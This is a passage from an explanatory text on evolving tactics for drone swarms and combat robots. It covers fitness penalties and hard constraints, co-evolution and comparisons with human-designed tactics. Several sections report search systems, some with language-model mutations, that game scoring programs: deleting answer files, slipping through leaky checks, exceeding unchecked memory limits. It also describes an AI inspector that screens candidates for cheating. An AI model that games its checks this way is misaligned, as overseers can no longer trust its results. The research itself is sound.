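| Tactic | Raids survived | Incursions per raid | Penalty 5 | Penalty 15 | Penalty 40 |
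|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 70% | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Enters sometimes | 85% | 0.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 65 |
| Enters often | 90% | 2 | 80 | 60 | 10 |

With a penalty of 15, entering the corridor raises a tactic's fitness as long as each incursion adds more than 15 percentage points of survival. The tactic that sometimes enters the corridor gains 30 points per incursion, so it wins. With a penalty of 40, the obedient tactic scores highest of these three. But a fourth tactic that survives 75% of raids and enters the corridor once in 50 raids would lose just 0.8 points to the penalty and win with 74.2. The obedient tactic would beat it only if the penalty were above 250, and a tactic that broke the rule more rarely could require an even larger penalty.

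Rare violations are also easy to miss. If the program scores each policy on 20 raids, the fourth tactic has about a 67% chance of completing all of them without an incursion. In that case, even a very large penalty would not lower its measured score.

The alternative is a hard constraint, which disqualifies any candidate that breaks the rule. Georgiev and colleagues describe scoring an illegal arrangement of cylinders as minus infinity, so that no other merit could make up for it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve set-up that combines the two approaches, rejecting malformed answers but subtracting only a small penalty for numerical instability. A hard constraint can stall a search if nearly every early candidate breaks the rule, because selection cannot distinguish a slight breach from a serious one. A designer can avoid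 this by using penalties early in the run and disqualification later.

Disqualification works only when the program detects the violation. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" checks, for instance when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program tested it only at separate points. Similarly, if the corridor simulator checked positions once a second, a drone flying at 40 metres per second could cross a 30-metre strip between two checks. Drones that happened to cross this way would escape disqualification, and selection would favour their timing even though no one intended it.

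Other checks fail because of how the software handles errors. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of evolving programs to improve computer systems, one evolved program hit an error because a memory limit was undefined. The program caught the error and carried on, which bypassed the limit.

A simulator can at least represent the corridor. But a rule against attacking people who are surrendering has no effect in a simulation where nobody can surrender, because neither a penalty nor a constraint can refer to something the simulation leaves out. A bred policy can therefore break such a rule without losing any points.

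Designers can also enforce a rule without adding it to the fitness score. In another StarCraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the learning units left the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent software took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked instead of adding a penalty for crossing it. Similarly, Fan and colleagues wrote code by hand that took over their simulated aircraft when a collision was imminent. Such an override can also run on the real drone, but it depends on the drone's sensors detecting the situation in time.

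### High scores that miss the point

Researchers have known for decades that evolution can produce designs that score well without doing what the designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts, including one from Krcah, who tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started nearest the ground rose. This produced creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

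GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, provides more examples. In one experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and every other candidate received a perfect score. In another project, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

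Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A random change is much more likely to produce a creature that falls over than one that jumps, because falling over takes only a tall body and jumping takes coordinated movement. The same reasoning applies to a drone swarm with a heavy penalty for losing aircraft, which needs only a single weight to stay far from the enemy but many to fight well.

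Recent program searches, in which language models write the mutations, have had the same problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a measure that would fall at each step of a geometric procedure and so track its progress. Some early candidates relied on a quantity that grew during the procedure, such as the number of certain objects created so far. Such a measure can fall at every step just by counting steps, without reflecting any change in the geometry.

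*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for deciding what a language model should keep in a limited working memory. The scoring program never checked whether a rule had kept to the limit, and the search found rules that scored well by exceeding it. The researchers added the check, repaired the affected programs and tested them again. They also discarded a later program because its high score came from violating another requirement that wasn't enforced.

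One such exploit can ruin a whole run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a candidate with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population. To prevent this, a separate AI agent reads each candidate's code and bars those it suspects of cheating from breeding. This suits program search, where the genome is readable code. When the genome is a list of 70,000 connection weights, an inspector would have to watch the simulated battles instead.

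None of these cases involves drone combat, and they do not show how often exploitation happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and people submit stories because they are surprising. Still, the cases span simulated bodies, electronic circuits, software repair and pure mathematics, and what they share is a search guided by a score. A designer of swarm tactics should expect the same thing and watch the winning swarm fight before trusting its score. (Some exploits rely on errors in the simulated physics, which is a problem for testing.)

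### Searching without scoring the task

If the trouble comes from scoring the task, one option is not to score it. Novelty search, a method developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer describes each behaviour with a few numbers, and the program keeps an archive of behaviours it has already seen. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the *k* most similar entries:

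novelty = (1/*k*) × (distance₁ + distance₂ + … + distanceₖ)

Suppose the designer describes a depot defence by the drones' average distance from the depot, and the archive holds defences at 50, 60 and 200 metres. With *k* = 2, a new defence at 55 metres is 5 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5. One at 120 metres is 60 and 70 metres from its nearest two, so its novelty is 65. The program ranks the second higher even if that defence loses every raid. The idea is that a losing behaviour may lead to a good one that a search for higher scores would never reach.

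Dharna and colleagues describe how Batra and co-workers used a method based on novelty search to find many ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. They varied how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and removed the usual rule that ended a trial when the body dropped too low. In one result, the humanoid moved on its hips and its feet almost never touched the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible.

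Rewards for novelty can go wrong too. In the game *Pokémon Red*, a learning agent earned a reward for each screen that looked new. It left the starting room quickly, then stopped in an area where animated water and flowers kept changing the picture and so kept earning it rewards. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. This was reinforcement learning again, but novelty search also depends on the designer's choice of what counts as different. If the description of a swarm included the drones' distance from the depot, the drones could keep earning credit by flying further away.

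Kaiser uses another score that doesn't measure performance on the task. Each robot in her swarms has two neural networks, one that chooses its actions and one that predicts its next sensor readings. Evolution rewards only accurate predictions, and the swarm's behaviour emerges as a by-product. In simulation, her robots assembled themselves into various structures, and she also evolved basic swarm behaviours on real wheeled robots. This approach avoids loopholes like the one in her example, where a robot rewarded for not hitting obstacles simply stands still. But it doesn't guarantee that a wanted behaviour will appear. In combat, the easiest way for a drone to predict accurately might be to keep away from the enemy.

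Kaiser could steer the results by fixing some of the predictions in advance, which again let the designer's goal shape what evolved. With novelty search, the designer applies a goal only after the search. The search can fill an archive with hundreds of different defences, but anyone who wants to use one must still test them in simulated raids and decide what counts as a good result.

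## Evolving against an opponent that also evolves

In most of the experiments described so far, the simulated enemy follows a script, and evolution can produce tactics that exploit it. If the intruders always approach the depot from the north, a policy that parks all five drones on the north side will stop every raid but leave the depot open from the south. The designer can randomise the direction of approach, but the intruders will still be predictable in other ways, such as never dodging or feinting, and nobody is likely to think of all of them.

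*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow such a winner can be. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. Core War has no vehicles, but people have written hundreds of warriors for it, so researchers can test an evolved warrior against many opponents it never met. The researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% on average.

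Co-evolution replaces the scripted enemy with one that also evolves, so a swarm's score depends on how good its opponent has become. A rise in win rate from 60% to 80% against a scripted enemy means that the swarm has become better at fighting that enemy, but a steady 50% against an evolving one could mean that both sides have improved or that neither has. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes earlier work by John Koza, who scored simulated pursuers and evaders against an existing optimal player. That gives an absolute standard, but nobody has an optimal player for swarm combat.

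### Gang Warfare

Ewert and colleagues built a game called Gang Warfare, in which a red gang and a blue gang start on opposite sides of a square playground. Each agent has a random strength. When two enemies collide, the weaker one dies and the survivor loses 10% of its strength. An agent that keeps its distance from the enemy regains 0.001 strength per time step, so recovering from 0.9 to 1.0 takes 100 steps.

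Each agent senses the distance to the nearest enemy, that enemy's strength and its own strength. It can move toward or away from the enemy, or at right angles to it, and evolved response curves link the readings to the movements. The score for a gang is

*C* = (*t*₁ − *e*₁) + (*t*₂ − *e*₂) + … + (*t*₂₀₀₀ − *e*₂₀₀₀)

where *t* is the number of its own members alive at each step and *e* is the number of living enemies. Suppose two gangs of equal size fight, and one kills five enemies at step 500 without losing anyone. If nobody else dies, it earns 5 × 1,500 = 7,500 points and the other gang gets −7,500. Two gangs that never fight both score 0, and so do two gangs that destroy each other at the same rate.

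The gangs evolved in turns, which Ewert and colleagues call eras. In each era, the search improved one gang's policy while the other's stayed fixed. Blue went first and evolved an orbiting attack. Its strong agents separated from its weak ones, crossed into red territory and killed the weak reds. They then circled the strong reds without touching them. They circled because they moved toward an enemy and at right angles to it at the same time, and this could bring a weaker red within reach.

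Red then evolved a counter, and blue evolved a defence against it in the third era. The strong blues moved close enough to keep the reds occupied while the weak ones retreated to a corner and recovered. The reds circled the strong blues but did not attack them. Later, a few blue decoys broke away and drew the reds into a chase, while the other blues hid along a wall. The reds never caught the decoys. Blue's response curves pushed every agent away from the enemy, but pushed the strong ones less, which was enough to split the gang into a strong front and a weak rear.

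This defence depended on the reds' tendency to avoid attacking strong opponents. Red lost that tendency when it evolved again in the fourth era, while blue still used the policy that had kept it alive for so long in the third. The whole red gang swept along the north wall and down the east wall with its strong agents in front, trapped the blues in a corner and quickly killed them.

Ewert and colleagues do not report a match between this aggressive red gang and the orbiting blue gang from the first era, so it is unclear whether red became better at fighting in general or only found the weak point of one defence.

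### Foxes vs. Rabbits

The game in which rabbits escape by reaching a hole guarded by foxes also ran in eras. There were 200 foxes and 50 rabbits, each with a fixed strength that decided who survived a fight. The foxes evolved first and learned to chase the rabbits. The rabbits then evolved to run away, and although they weren't trying to reach the hole, many escaped because the foxes happened to drive them toward it.

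In the next era, the foxes stopped driving the rabbits and occupied the corners of the playground. The rabbits stayed in the middle because they had foxes to run from on every side.

The rabbits evolved again and ran straight to the hole. They were running toward the nearest foxes, which were sitting in a corner behind it, but anyone watching would have concluded that the rabbits had finally learned where the hole was. Selection did not favor rabbits that knew where the hole was over rabbits that ran toward foxes, because both would have escaped these particular foxes equally often. If the foxes had moved to the opposite corner, the same policy would probably have taken the rabbits away from the hole and into the foxes.

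After further turns, the rabbits evolved a flanking manoeuvre. They waited while the foxes closed in, then broke out away from the hole, and the foxes followed in a clump. The rabbits then split up and ran back around both sides of the clump. This worked because each fox could sense only the nearest rabbit, so a few rabbits near the clump kept the foxes occupied while the others slipped past. Eventually too few rabbits were left to hold the foxes' attention, and the foxes moved back to the hole and blocked it. Foxes with a wider view might have defeated the manoeuvre from the start.

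Three of the same researchers applied alternating evolution to a more obviously military problem in *Competitive Evolution of Tactical Multiswarm Dynamics* (Yu, Thompson and Marks, 2013), where one swarm defended an important person against attacking swarms. The attackers evolved rushing, splitting and baiting. The defenders evolved both proactive and reactive solutions, which Yu and colleagues report had varying levels of success.

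### How an arms race can fail

Each new tactic in these games beat the one before it, but that does not prove the tactics were improving overall. Watson and Pollack (2001) point out in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The table gives invented win rates for three swarm tactics. A mass attacks in one body, a pincer attacks from two sides, and a screen spreads out in a wide, thin line. The pincer catches the mass between its two halves, the screen is wide enough to meet both halves of the pincer, and the mass breaks through the screen.

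| Win rate of | against mass | against pincer | against screen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Pincer | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Screen | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose red starts with the mass. Blue evolves the pincer, red replies with the screen, and blue replies with the mass. Red then evolves the pincer, blue the screen, and red the mass again. Each new tactic in these six eras wins 80% of its battles against the current enemy, but red ends up with the tactic it started with, and none of the tactics has an average win rate above 50%.

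Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against those of earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. The six eras contain only local progress. They write that the pioneering attempts to evolve competing robots made some real progress at first but consistently ended in cycles of this kind.

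Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *AgilePE (2026)*, a study of drone pursuit and evasion, warns that training each side only against the latest version of the other makes policies oscillate and forget what they had learned. However, *Governing Strategic Dynamics (2025)* notes that cycling can also help by preserving a variety of tactics and stopping the search from settling on one too early.

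A second failure occurs when the sides are badly matched. If the depot's defenders stop every raid, every attacking genome scores zero and every defending genome gets a perfect score, so neither side has differences in score for selection to act on. Scoring partial success makes this less likely. The rabbits were outnumbered four to one, but they earned points for staying alive as well as for escaping, so a rabbit policy could improve before any rabbit reached the hole.

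The opposite danger is that both sides stop improving while they are still poor. Ficici and Pollack called such outcomes "mediocre stable states" in 1998. For example, timid attackers might evolve alongside defenders that are good only at stopping timid attackers. No small change would then help either side, so the arms race would end.

This possibility makes one military study hard to interpret. In *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition*, McDonald and Upton (2005) co-evolved red and blue ground forces in MANA, a combat model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency, as part of work for the US Marine Corps. Each side had four settings to evolve: how large a group to stay in, how strongly to move toward friends and toward enemies, and how far to keep from friends. Each population had 30 genomes. The sides took turns evolving, with six turns each and 30 generations per turn. Each genome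 fought the best genome on the other side and was scored by comparing the two forces' losses.

The expected arms race hardly happened. In every turn, Blue's best settings had it pursue the enemy, with weights between 19 and 37, and Red's had it avoid the enemy, with weights between −81 and −87. The highest and lowest scores also changed little from turn to turn.

McDonald and Upton suggest that the best solutions may have been fairly robust, or that these eight settings had only a limited effect on who won. A mediocre stable state would look much the same, and a test against forces from outside the run could have helped to distinguish these explanations. McDonald and Upton kept the number of settings small so that they could still analyse the resulting behaviour, but this also limited how far either force could develop tactics that were new to the other.

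### Keeping old opponents

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep an archive of past opponents, sometimes called a hall of fame, and test new candidates against it. In the three-tactic example, suppose a fourth tactic wins 60% of its battles against each of the others. If the program scores candidates only against the current enemy, it never chooses the fourth tactic, because one of the specialists always wins 80% against that enemy. Once the archive holds all three older tactics and every candidate fights all of them, each specialist averages 50% and the fourth tactic averages 60%, so the program chooses the fourth.

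Testing genomes against many archived opponents takes a lot of computing time. Douglas and colleagues ran 128 battles for each genome, or almost 17 million in a full run. Running 128 battles for each genome against each of 50 archived opponents would bring the total to about 840 million.

A program can save time by drawing a few opponents at random from the archive. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's predator-and-prey experiments with simulated robots, each candidate faced ten opponents, however large the archive grew. But a small sample can miss weaknesses. A candidate that loses to 5% of the opponents in the archive has about a 60% chance of facing none of them in ten draws.

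Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four ways of choosing opponents and gave each 75 billion simulation steps. The first was the simple archive. The second removed weaker opponents from the archive, but worked best when the archive could still hold up to 25,000. The third filled one archive from ten separately evolving populations to make the opponents more varied.

The fourth, called the Generalist method, has no archive. It keeps 80 policies on each side and improves copies of ten of them against ten selected opponents for 20 generations. It then tests the improved copies against all 80 opponents and keeps only those that outperform the worst of the existing policies. A copy that has only learned to exploit the ten opponents it trained against is likely to fail this test.

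All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but the Generalist method did best. This result comes from one kind of contest between robots, so it doesn't establish which method would suit a swarm. It does suggest that a program should test candidates against opponents they did not train on during the search as well as at the end.

Random opponents are easier to supply, since the program can generate as many as it needs. Nolfi and Pagliuca point out that these opponents never get stronger, so training against them cannot prepare a policy for a strong enemy.

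### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues directly tested the effect of keeping old opponents. Their method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place. It starts with one Core War program and evolves a second to defeat it. In the full version, each later program must defeat all the earlier ones.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutates the programs by rewriting them. Within each round, the search sorts programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting and kept only the best program overall, the search did worse.

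All the programs in a battle fight at once in the same memory. A battle between *N* programs awards *N* points at a constant rate, split equally among the programs still alive. In a duel, two programs that both survive to the end get 1 point each. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0.5. Like the Gang Warfare score, this rewards both surviving and killing early.

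Kumar and colleagues ran the method from 96 different starting programs and varied how many past champions each new program had to face. To measure progress, they tested the champions in duels against 317 human-written programs. The champions beat or tied more of these programs as the rounds went on. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% of them and beat or tied nearly 85%.

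Scores against the human programs rose even when each new program faced only the latest champion, so improvement did not require a long memory. This may be partly because every round began its search with all the earlier champions in its starting population, even those the new program did not have to fight. Facing the last ten champions instead of only the latest did reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, and found 77% fewer with the longer memory.

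Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written programs, but not in their code. The trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

They also tried to predict results without running battles. A simple statistical model, given only a numerical summary of a program's code, explained about 46% of the variation in how many human-written programs that program beat or tied. That might be accurate enough to discard poor candidates before running tests against a large archive that need a lot of computation, but it isn't accurate enough to choose a winner.

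Core War is a contest between programs in a small, fully known world, so these figures are weak evidence of how much an archive would help drones. The experiment is useful because it has a large collection of opponents from outside the search, which most studies of evolved combat lack.

### Joining evolution to reinforcement learning

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) uses an archive of opponents in a simulation of long-range combat between uncrewed aircraft. Each side has two aircraft, which makes it a small team rather than a swarm, and each aircraft carries four missiles. They fight over an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. A battle ends when one team has no aircraft left, or after 15 minutes, when the team with more survivors wins.

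Reinforcement learning does most of the training. It adjusts a single neural network, which both aircraft on the learning team use to choose among ten commands such as turning, diving or launching a missile. Every 20 battles, an evolutionary step makes five altered copies of the network and tests each one in ten battles. If the best copy beats the original by a set margin, the program moves the original's weights part of the way toward the copy's:

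θ_new = (1 − τ) × θ + τ × θ_best

With τ = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 in the original and 0.7 in the best copy would become 0.52. The program also saves the best copy's battles so that the reinforcement learning can reuse them.

The opponents come from a pool of up to 50 policies. The pool starts with a hand-written, rule-based policy, and the program adds its own network whenever that network wins more than half its battles against the rule-based one. Each opponent's difficulty rating is its win rate against the rule-based policy. The program mostly picks opponents near a target difficulty and raises the target as the network improves, so the network rarely faces opponents that are far too strong or too weak for it.

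The network's win rate settled at about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 battles. Li and colleagues then ran it in 1,000 battles against each of several networks trained by other methods, and it came out ahead of all of them. A version trained without the changing pool also reached a high win rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a single strategy, which is plausible, but they report only that version's win rates during training.

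The difficulty rating also has a weakness, because it ranks every opponent by how well that opponent does against one fixed policy. Suppose the rule-based policy fights like the mass in the three-tactic example. The pincer beats it 80% of the time, so the pincer counts as a difficult opponent. The screen beats it only 20% of the time, so the program would never add the screen to the pool. A network that had learned the pincer would then get no practice against the screen, the only one of the three tactics that usually beats the pincer.

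## How evolved tactics compare with human designs

To show that evolution designs better tactics than people do, a study has to put evolved and human designs through the same test. Few studies have done this. Ilachinski's pincer beat a force that he had not tuned for any mission, and Douglas and colleagues compared their drone teams only with random teams and a simpler search method. In a fair test, a competent designer would get the same vehicles and mission and a reasonable amount of time, and both designs would then face the same opponents.

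### Gains over an untrained swarm

In their master's thesis, *The American Way of Swarm*, US Air Force officers Schuety and Will (2018) bred a defence for a simulated base. Fifty drones search for 150 attackers, who start from five places. The drones are unarmed, and imaginary friendly forces remove each attacker that a drone finds.

Each drone keeps a map that gives every square a heat value, and it usually flies to the hottest adjacent square. Sighting an attacker heats the surrounding squares, which draws in other drones, while searching a square cools it. The genome is six numbers, including how much heat a sighting adds, how far the heat spreads and how far from the base a drone may go.

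The attackers and defenders took turns evolving. Schuety and Will measured the defenders' progress by testing them against a fixed set of strong attackers they had bred in earlier runs. After 780,000 games, which took two days, average damage to the base had fallen from just over 120% to 41%, on a scale that runs past 100%.

The thesis describes this as a reduction of 78–82%. That figure appears to be in percentage points, since a fall from 120% to 41% is about 79 points. Relative to its starting level, the damage fell by about two-thirds.

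The 120% let through was the average for 100 genomes that the program had spread evenly over the possible settings, not the result of a human design. The best ten of those genomes averaged 70% against the same attackers. Selecting those ten, before any breeding, therefore accounted for about 50 of the 79 points of improvement, and breeding and further selection accounted for the other 29.

The evolved defenders patrol only slightly beyond the distance from which attackers can hit the base, and they respond strongly to a sighting. Schuety and Will explain why both tactics make sense, and an officer who knew the rules of the game could plausibly have come up with them in advance. The evolved attackers' tactic is a better candidate for a real discovery. They struck almost at once, when as few as 15 of the 50 defending drones had taken off.

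Schuety and Will's thesis includes no human-designed defence for comparison. They write only that, with more research, the process may turn out to be faster and more successful than a programmer.

Behjat, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robot Swarm Tactics over Complex Adversarial Environments*, also measured improvement from a random start. Their simulated swarm of up to 60 ground and air robots searches a few city blocks for victims in one of three buildings. An evolved neural network divides the swarm into squads, gives each squad a destination and sets how carefully it avoids hostile units. Hand-written routines then plan the paths and keep the formations.

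In the first experiment, which had no moving enemies, 20 generations of evolution shortened the average mission by seven minutes, or 25%. The final network took an average of 20.7 minutes on its training missions and 20.5 minutes on six new ones, so it had not just memorised the training missions.

Human design mattered more than that 25%. The network chooses from a short list of places on the map, which a hand-written formula compiles by weighing the travel time to each place against the chance of finding the victims there. When Behjat and colleagues removed the list and evolved new networks, none of the resulting swarms could finish a mission within the 40-minute limit.

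Behjat and colleagues argue that hand-written tactics are tedious to produce and scale badly to large swarms. This may well be true, but they did not test any hand-written tactics.

### Tactics that match the manual

Evolved tactics can also be compared with military doctrine, which records what soldiers already think works. In *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams*, Wilson, King and Peterson (2021) used doctrine to judge small teams of simulated robots at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

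The teams could include three kinds of robot. A tank can see and shoot up to 100 metres. A scout is faster and sees up to 150 metres, but has no weapon. An artillery robot fires explosive shells up to 200 metres but has no sensor, so a teammate has to tell it where to aim. Evolution could change a team's make-up and each robot's behaviour. Win rate made up 60% of the score, and the number and condition of surviving robots made up the other 40%.

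In one mission, five defenders had to keep two attackers out of a zone for 25 seconds. The best defending teams consistently had one scout and four artillery robots. In another, the defenders had to protect a particular robot, and they evolved a decoy. A tank charged the attacking artillery and drew its fire while a defending artillery robot shelled the attackers from a distance and the protected robot hid in a corner.

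Wilson and colleagues compared these tactics with two official definitions of "combined arms". Under the US Army's definition, different weapons used together must achieve more than they would separately or one after another. Under the Marine Corps's definition, an enemy who counters one weapon must become more exposed to another. The decoy fits the second definition well. If the attacking artillery fired at the tank, it left the defending artillery free to shell it, and if it ignored the tank, the tank would destroy it.

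This is evidence that evolution can rediscover an idea that armies already have, but not that it can improve on the idea. The Army's definition is also easy to meet in this game. A scout cannot shoot and an artillery robot cannot see, so any winning team of the two must have combined them. Evolution's selection of this team over five tanks is more informative, because each tank could have found and shot an attacker by itself.

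A comparison with a human design would have been easy to add. An officer could have picked five robots and their behaviours from the same menu, and the simulator could have measured both teams' win rates.

### Evolved fighter tactics

Unlike most swarm missions, air combat already has human experts. Around 2000, Robert Smith, Bruce Dike and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to breed tactics for a simulated X-31, an experimental fighter that stayed controllable at steep angles where an ordinary aircraft would stall. The tactics were if-then rules that chose the next manoeuvre from the state of the fight. The opponent's behaviour was fixed at first, but later it learned too. The aim was to find uses for an aircraft that flew in a new way, so there was little established human practice to beat.

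The best-known contest between an evolved controller and a pilot took place in October 2015 and involved ALPHA, a program that controls a flight of simulated fighters. A small company called Psibernetix built ALPHA with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes it. One program receives the data from all the aircraft and commands each of them, so ALPHA is not a swarm in the strict sense.

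ALPHA makes its decisions with fuzzy logic, which lets a rule use words such as "close" and "far" without a sharp line between them. In an invented example, an enemy at 40 kilometres might count as 25% close and 75% far. One rule sets the aircraft's defensiveness at 90% when an enemy is close, and another sets it at 10% when an enemy is far. In a simple version of the method, the program weights each answer by how well its rule applies:

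0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

As the enemy approaches, the figure climbs smoothly towards 90%.

A fuzzy rulebook normally has a rule for every combination of words, so the number of rules multiplies with each added input, as it did in the drone rulebook that needed 625 entries for four sensors. ALPHA has more than 150 inputs. With three words for each of 150 inputs, a single rulebook would need 3¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

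A fuzzy tree avoids this by splitting the problem into small decisions that feed into one another. To work out how defensive an aircraft should be, ALPHA first combines the distance to an enemy with the altitudes of both aircraft, which gives the enemy's effective range. It then combines that range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn. With three words per input, each step needs 27 rules, or 54 in total. A single rulebook covering all five original inputs would need 243.

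Dividing the inputs among separate branches excludes some combinations. If two inputs matter only when they occur together, and the designer has put them in different branches, no single rule can refer to both. The designer therefore has to know a good deal about air combat before the search begins.

In *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control*, Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch (2015) used a genetic algorithm to set both the rules and the boundaries of the words in them for a simulated squadron attacking ground targets. They wrote that no published method could easily be adapted for comparison.

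For ALPHA, the company replaced the standard genetic algorithm with its own system, EVE, which is itself a fuzzy tree. Like the standard algorithm, EVE repeatedly scores controllers and makes new ones. The controllers first fought a program that the Air Force laboratory had used before, and later fought fixed versions of ALPHA. Their score fell continuously while enemies threatened them, so a safe win earned more than a narrow one.

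### The contests with Gene Lee

Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, had taught aerial combat and controlled or flown in thousands of intercepts. He could easily beat the laboratory's older program, but in repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA, he shot down no aircraft and ALPHA shot him down every time. Reilly (2016), in *Beyond video games*, a University of Cincinnati press release, adds that ALPHA also beat other experts, even when its aircraft were deliberately handicapped in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

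These results are impressive for a program that ran on a cheap desktop computer. But they are weak evidence that evolution designs better tactics than people do, mainly because Lee worked on the project himself. He co-authored the 2016 paper and helped develop ALPHA's tactics. According to Reilly, the company put his advice directly into the fuzzy rules.

Ernest and Cohen report that when the first generation of ALPHA fought a version of itself, both sides often lost heavily. Lee and the company then worked out tactics to make up for ALPHA's weaker missiles and exploit its larger numbers. The revised ALPHA destroyed the other side with few or no losses. Their paper does not separate the effect of Lee's tactics from that of further training, so a sceptic could credit the improvement to human design.

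The forces were also unequal. In the mission that Ernest and Cohen analyse, ALPHA has four aircraft and its opponent has two, but the opponent has longer-range missiles, twice as many per aircraft, and the support of a radar plane. Under the simple Lanchester equations, each aircraft on the smaller side must be four times as effective as each on the larger side to make a two-against-four fight even. Those equations are too crude for missile combat, but they suggest that two extra aircraft are a large advantage.

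Speed may explain part of the result. ALPHA could reassess the whole battle every 6.5 milliseconds, while a person takes at least 150 milliseconds to react to something they see. Lee said it responded instantly to his changes of course and missile launches. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the older program also ran on a computer and Lee beat it easily. But a contest between a pilot and a program tests reactions and tactics together.

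Ernest and Cohen call their findings preliminary, leave the formal results to later papers, and do not say how many fights there were with Lee. A test of the design method would have compared the evolved program with one designed by people. Lee and a programmer could have filled in the same fuzzy tree by hand, and the two versions could have fought with equal forces. Reilly mentions a similar comparison, in which early versions of ALPHA competed against a manually tuned version, but gives no scores.

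### Human experts and real robots

The most direct comparison comes from a series of non-combat experiments at a laboratory in Brussels, which Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues published in 2014 and 2015. They used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. Twenty robots had to do tasks such as gathering in a shelter, or spreading out over an area while avoiding forbidden patches.

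Francesca and colleagues compared designs from three sources. EvoStick evolved a neural network that linked each robot's sensors directly to its wheels. AutoMoDe-Vanilla assembled each robot's program from a small set of ready-made modules, which were either behaviours, such as moving towards a light, or conditions for switching between behaviours. The third source was five researchers with experience of programming robot swarms, who wrote some programs however they liked and had to build others from Vanilla's modules.

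The experts and both automatic methods designed their programs in simulation, and the programs then ran on the real robots. On five tasks that were new to both methods, Vanilla did better than EvoStick. The experts who used the modules did better than both, and also better than the experts who could program freely. This is surprising, because the free programmers could have written similar modules themselves. The modules seem to have kept both people and the search program away from designs that worked only in simulation.

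In 2015 the group introduced Chocolate, which used the same modules as Vanilla but searched their combinations more effectively. Chocolate outperformed both Vanilla and the human designers. Francesca and colleagues described it as the first automatic method to outperform a human designer of robot swarms, at least under specific experimental conditions.

Chocolate is not a genetic algorithm, though. It races candidates against one another over a series of trials, drops those that fall clearly behind, and generates new candidates similar to the survivors. Like evolution, it scores, selects and varies candidates, but it has no crossover. It also worked with modules written by people. EvoStick is the method in these experiments that most resembles the evolved drone controllers, and it did not beat the experts who used modules.

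The conditions favoured the automatic methods in some ways. The experts had only a few hours for each task, while the automatic methods could run a very large number of simulations. A team with months to work on one mission might do better. None of the robots faced an enemy, so the experiments do not show whether people or programs are better at anticipating one.

The table lists these comparisons, but only the last two rows compare an automatic design with a human one for the same robots and tasks.

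| Study | Setting | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuety and Will | Base defence, simulated | The same swarm with untrained settings | Average damage fell from just over 120% to 41% |
| Behjat and colleagues | Urban search, simulated | Random starting policies | Missions became 25% shorter |
| Wilson and colleagues | Small robot battles, simulated | Definitions of combined arms | Some evolved tactics fitted the definitions |
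| Ernest and Cohen | Four fighters against two, simulated | A pilot who had helped to develop the tactics | ALPHA won every reported fight with him |
| Francesca and colleagues, EvoStick | Five tasks, real robots | Experts using ready-made modules | The experts did better |
| Francesca and colleagues, Chocolate | Five tasks, real robots | Experts using ready-made modules | Chocolate did better |

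The Brussels experiments also give a reason to distrust rankings from simulation. In the group's earlier tests, EvoStick outscored Vanilla in simulation, but Vanilla did better on the real robots. Every combat result in the table comes from simulation, so even an evolved tactic that clearly beat a human design there could lose to it in real flight.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

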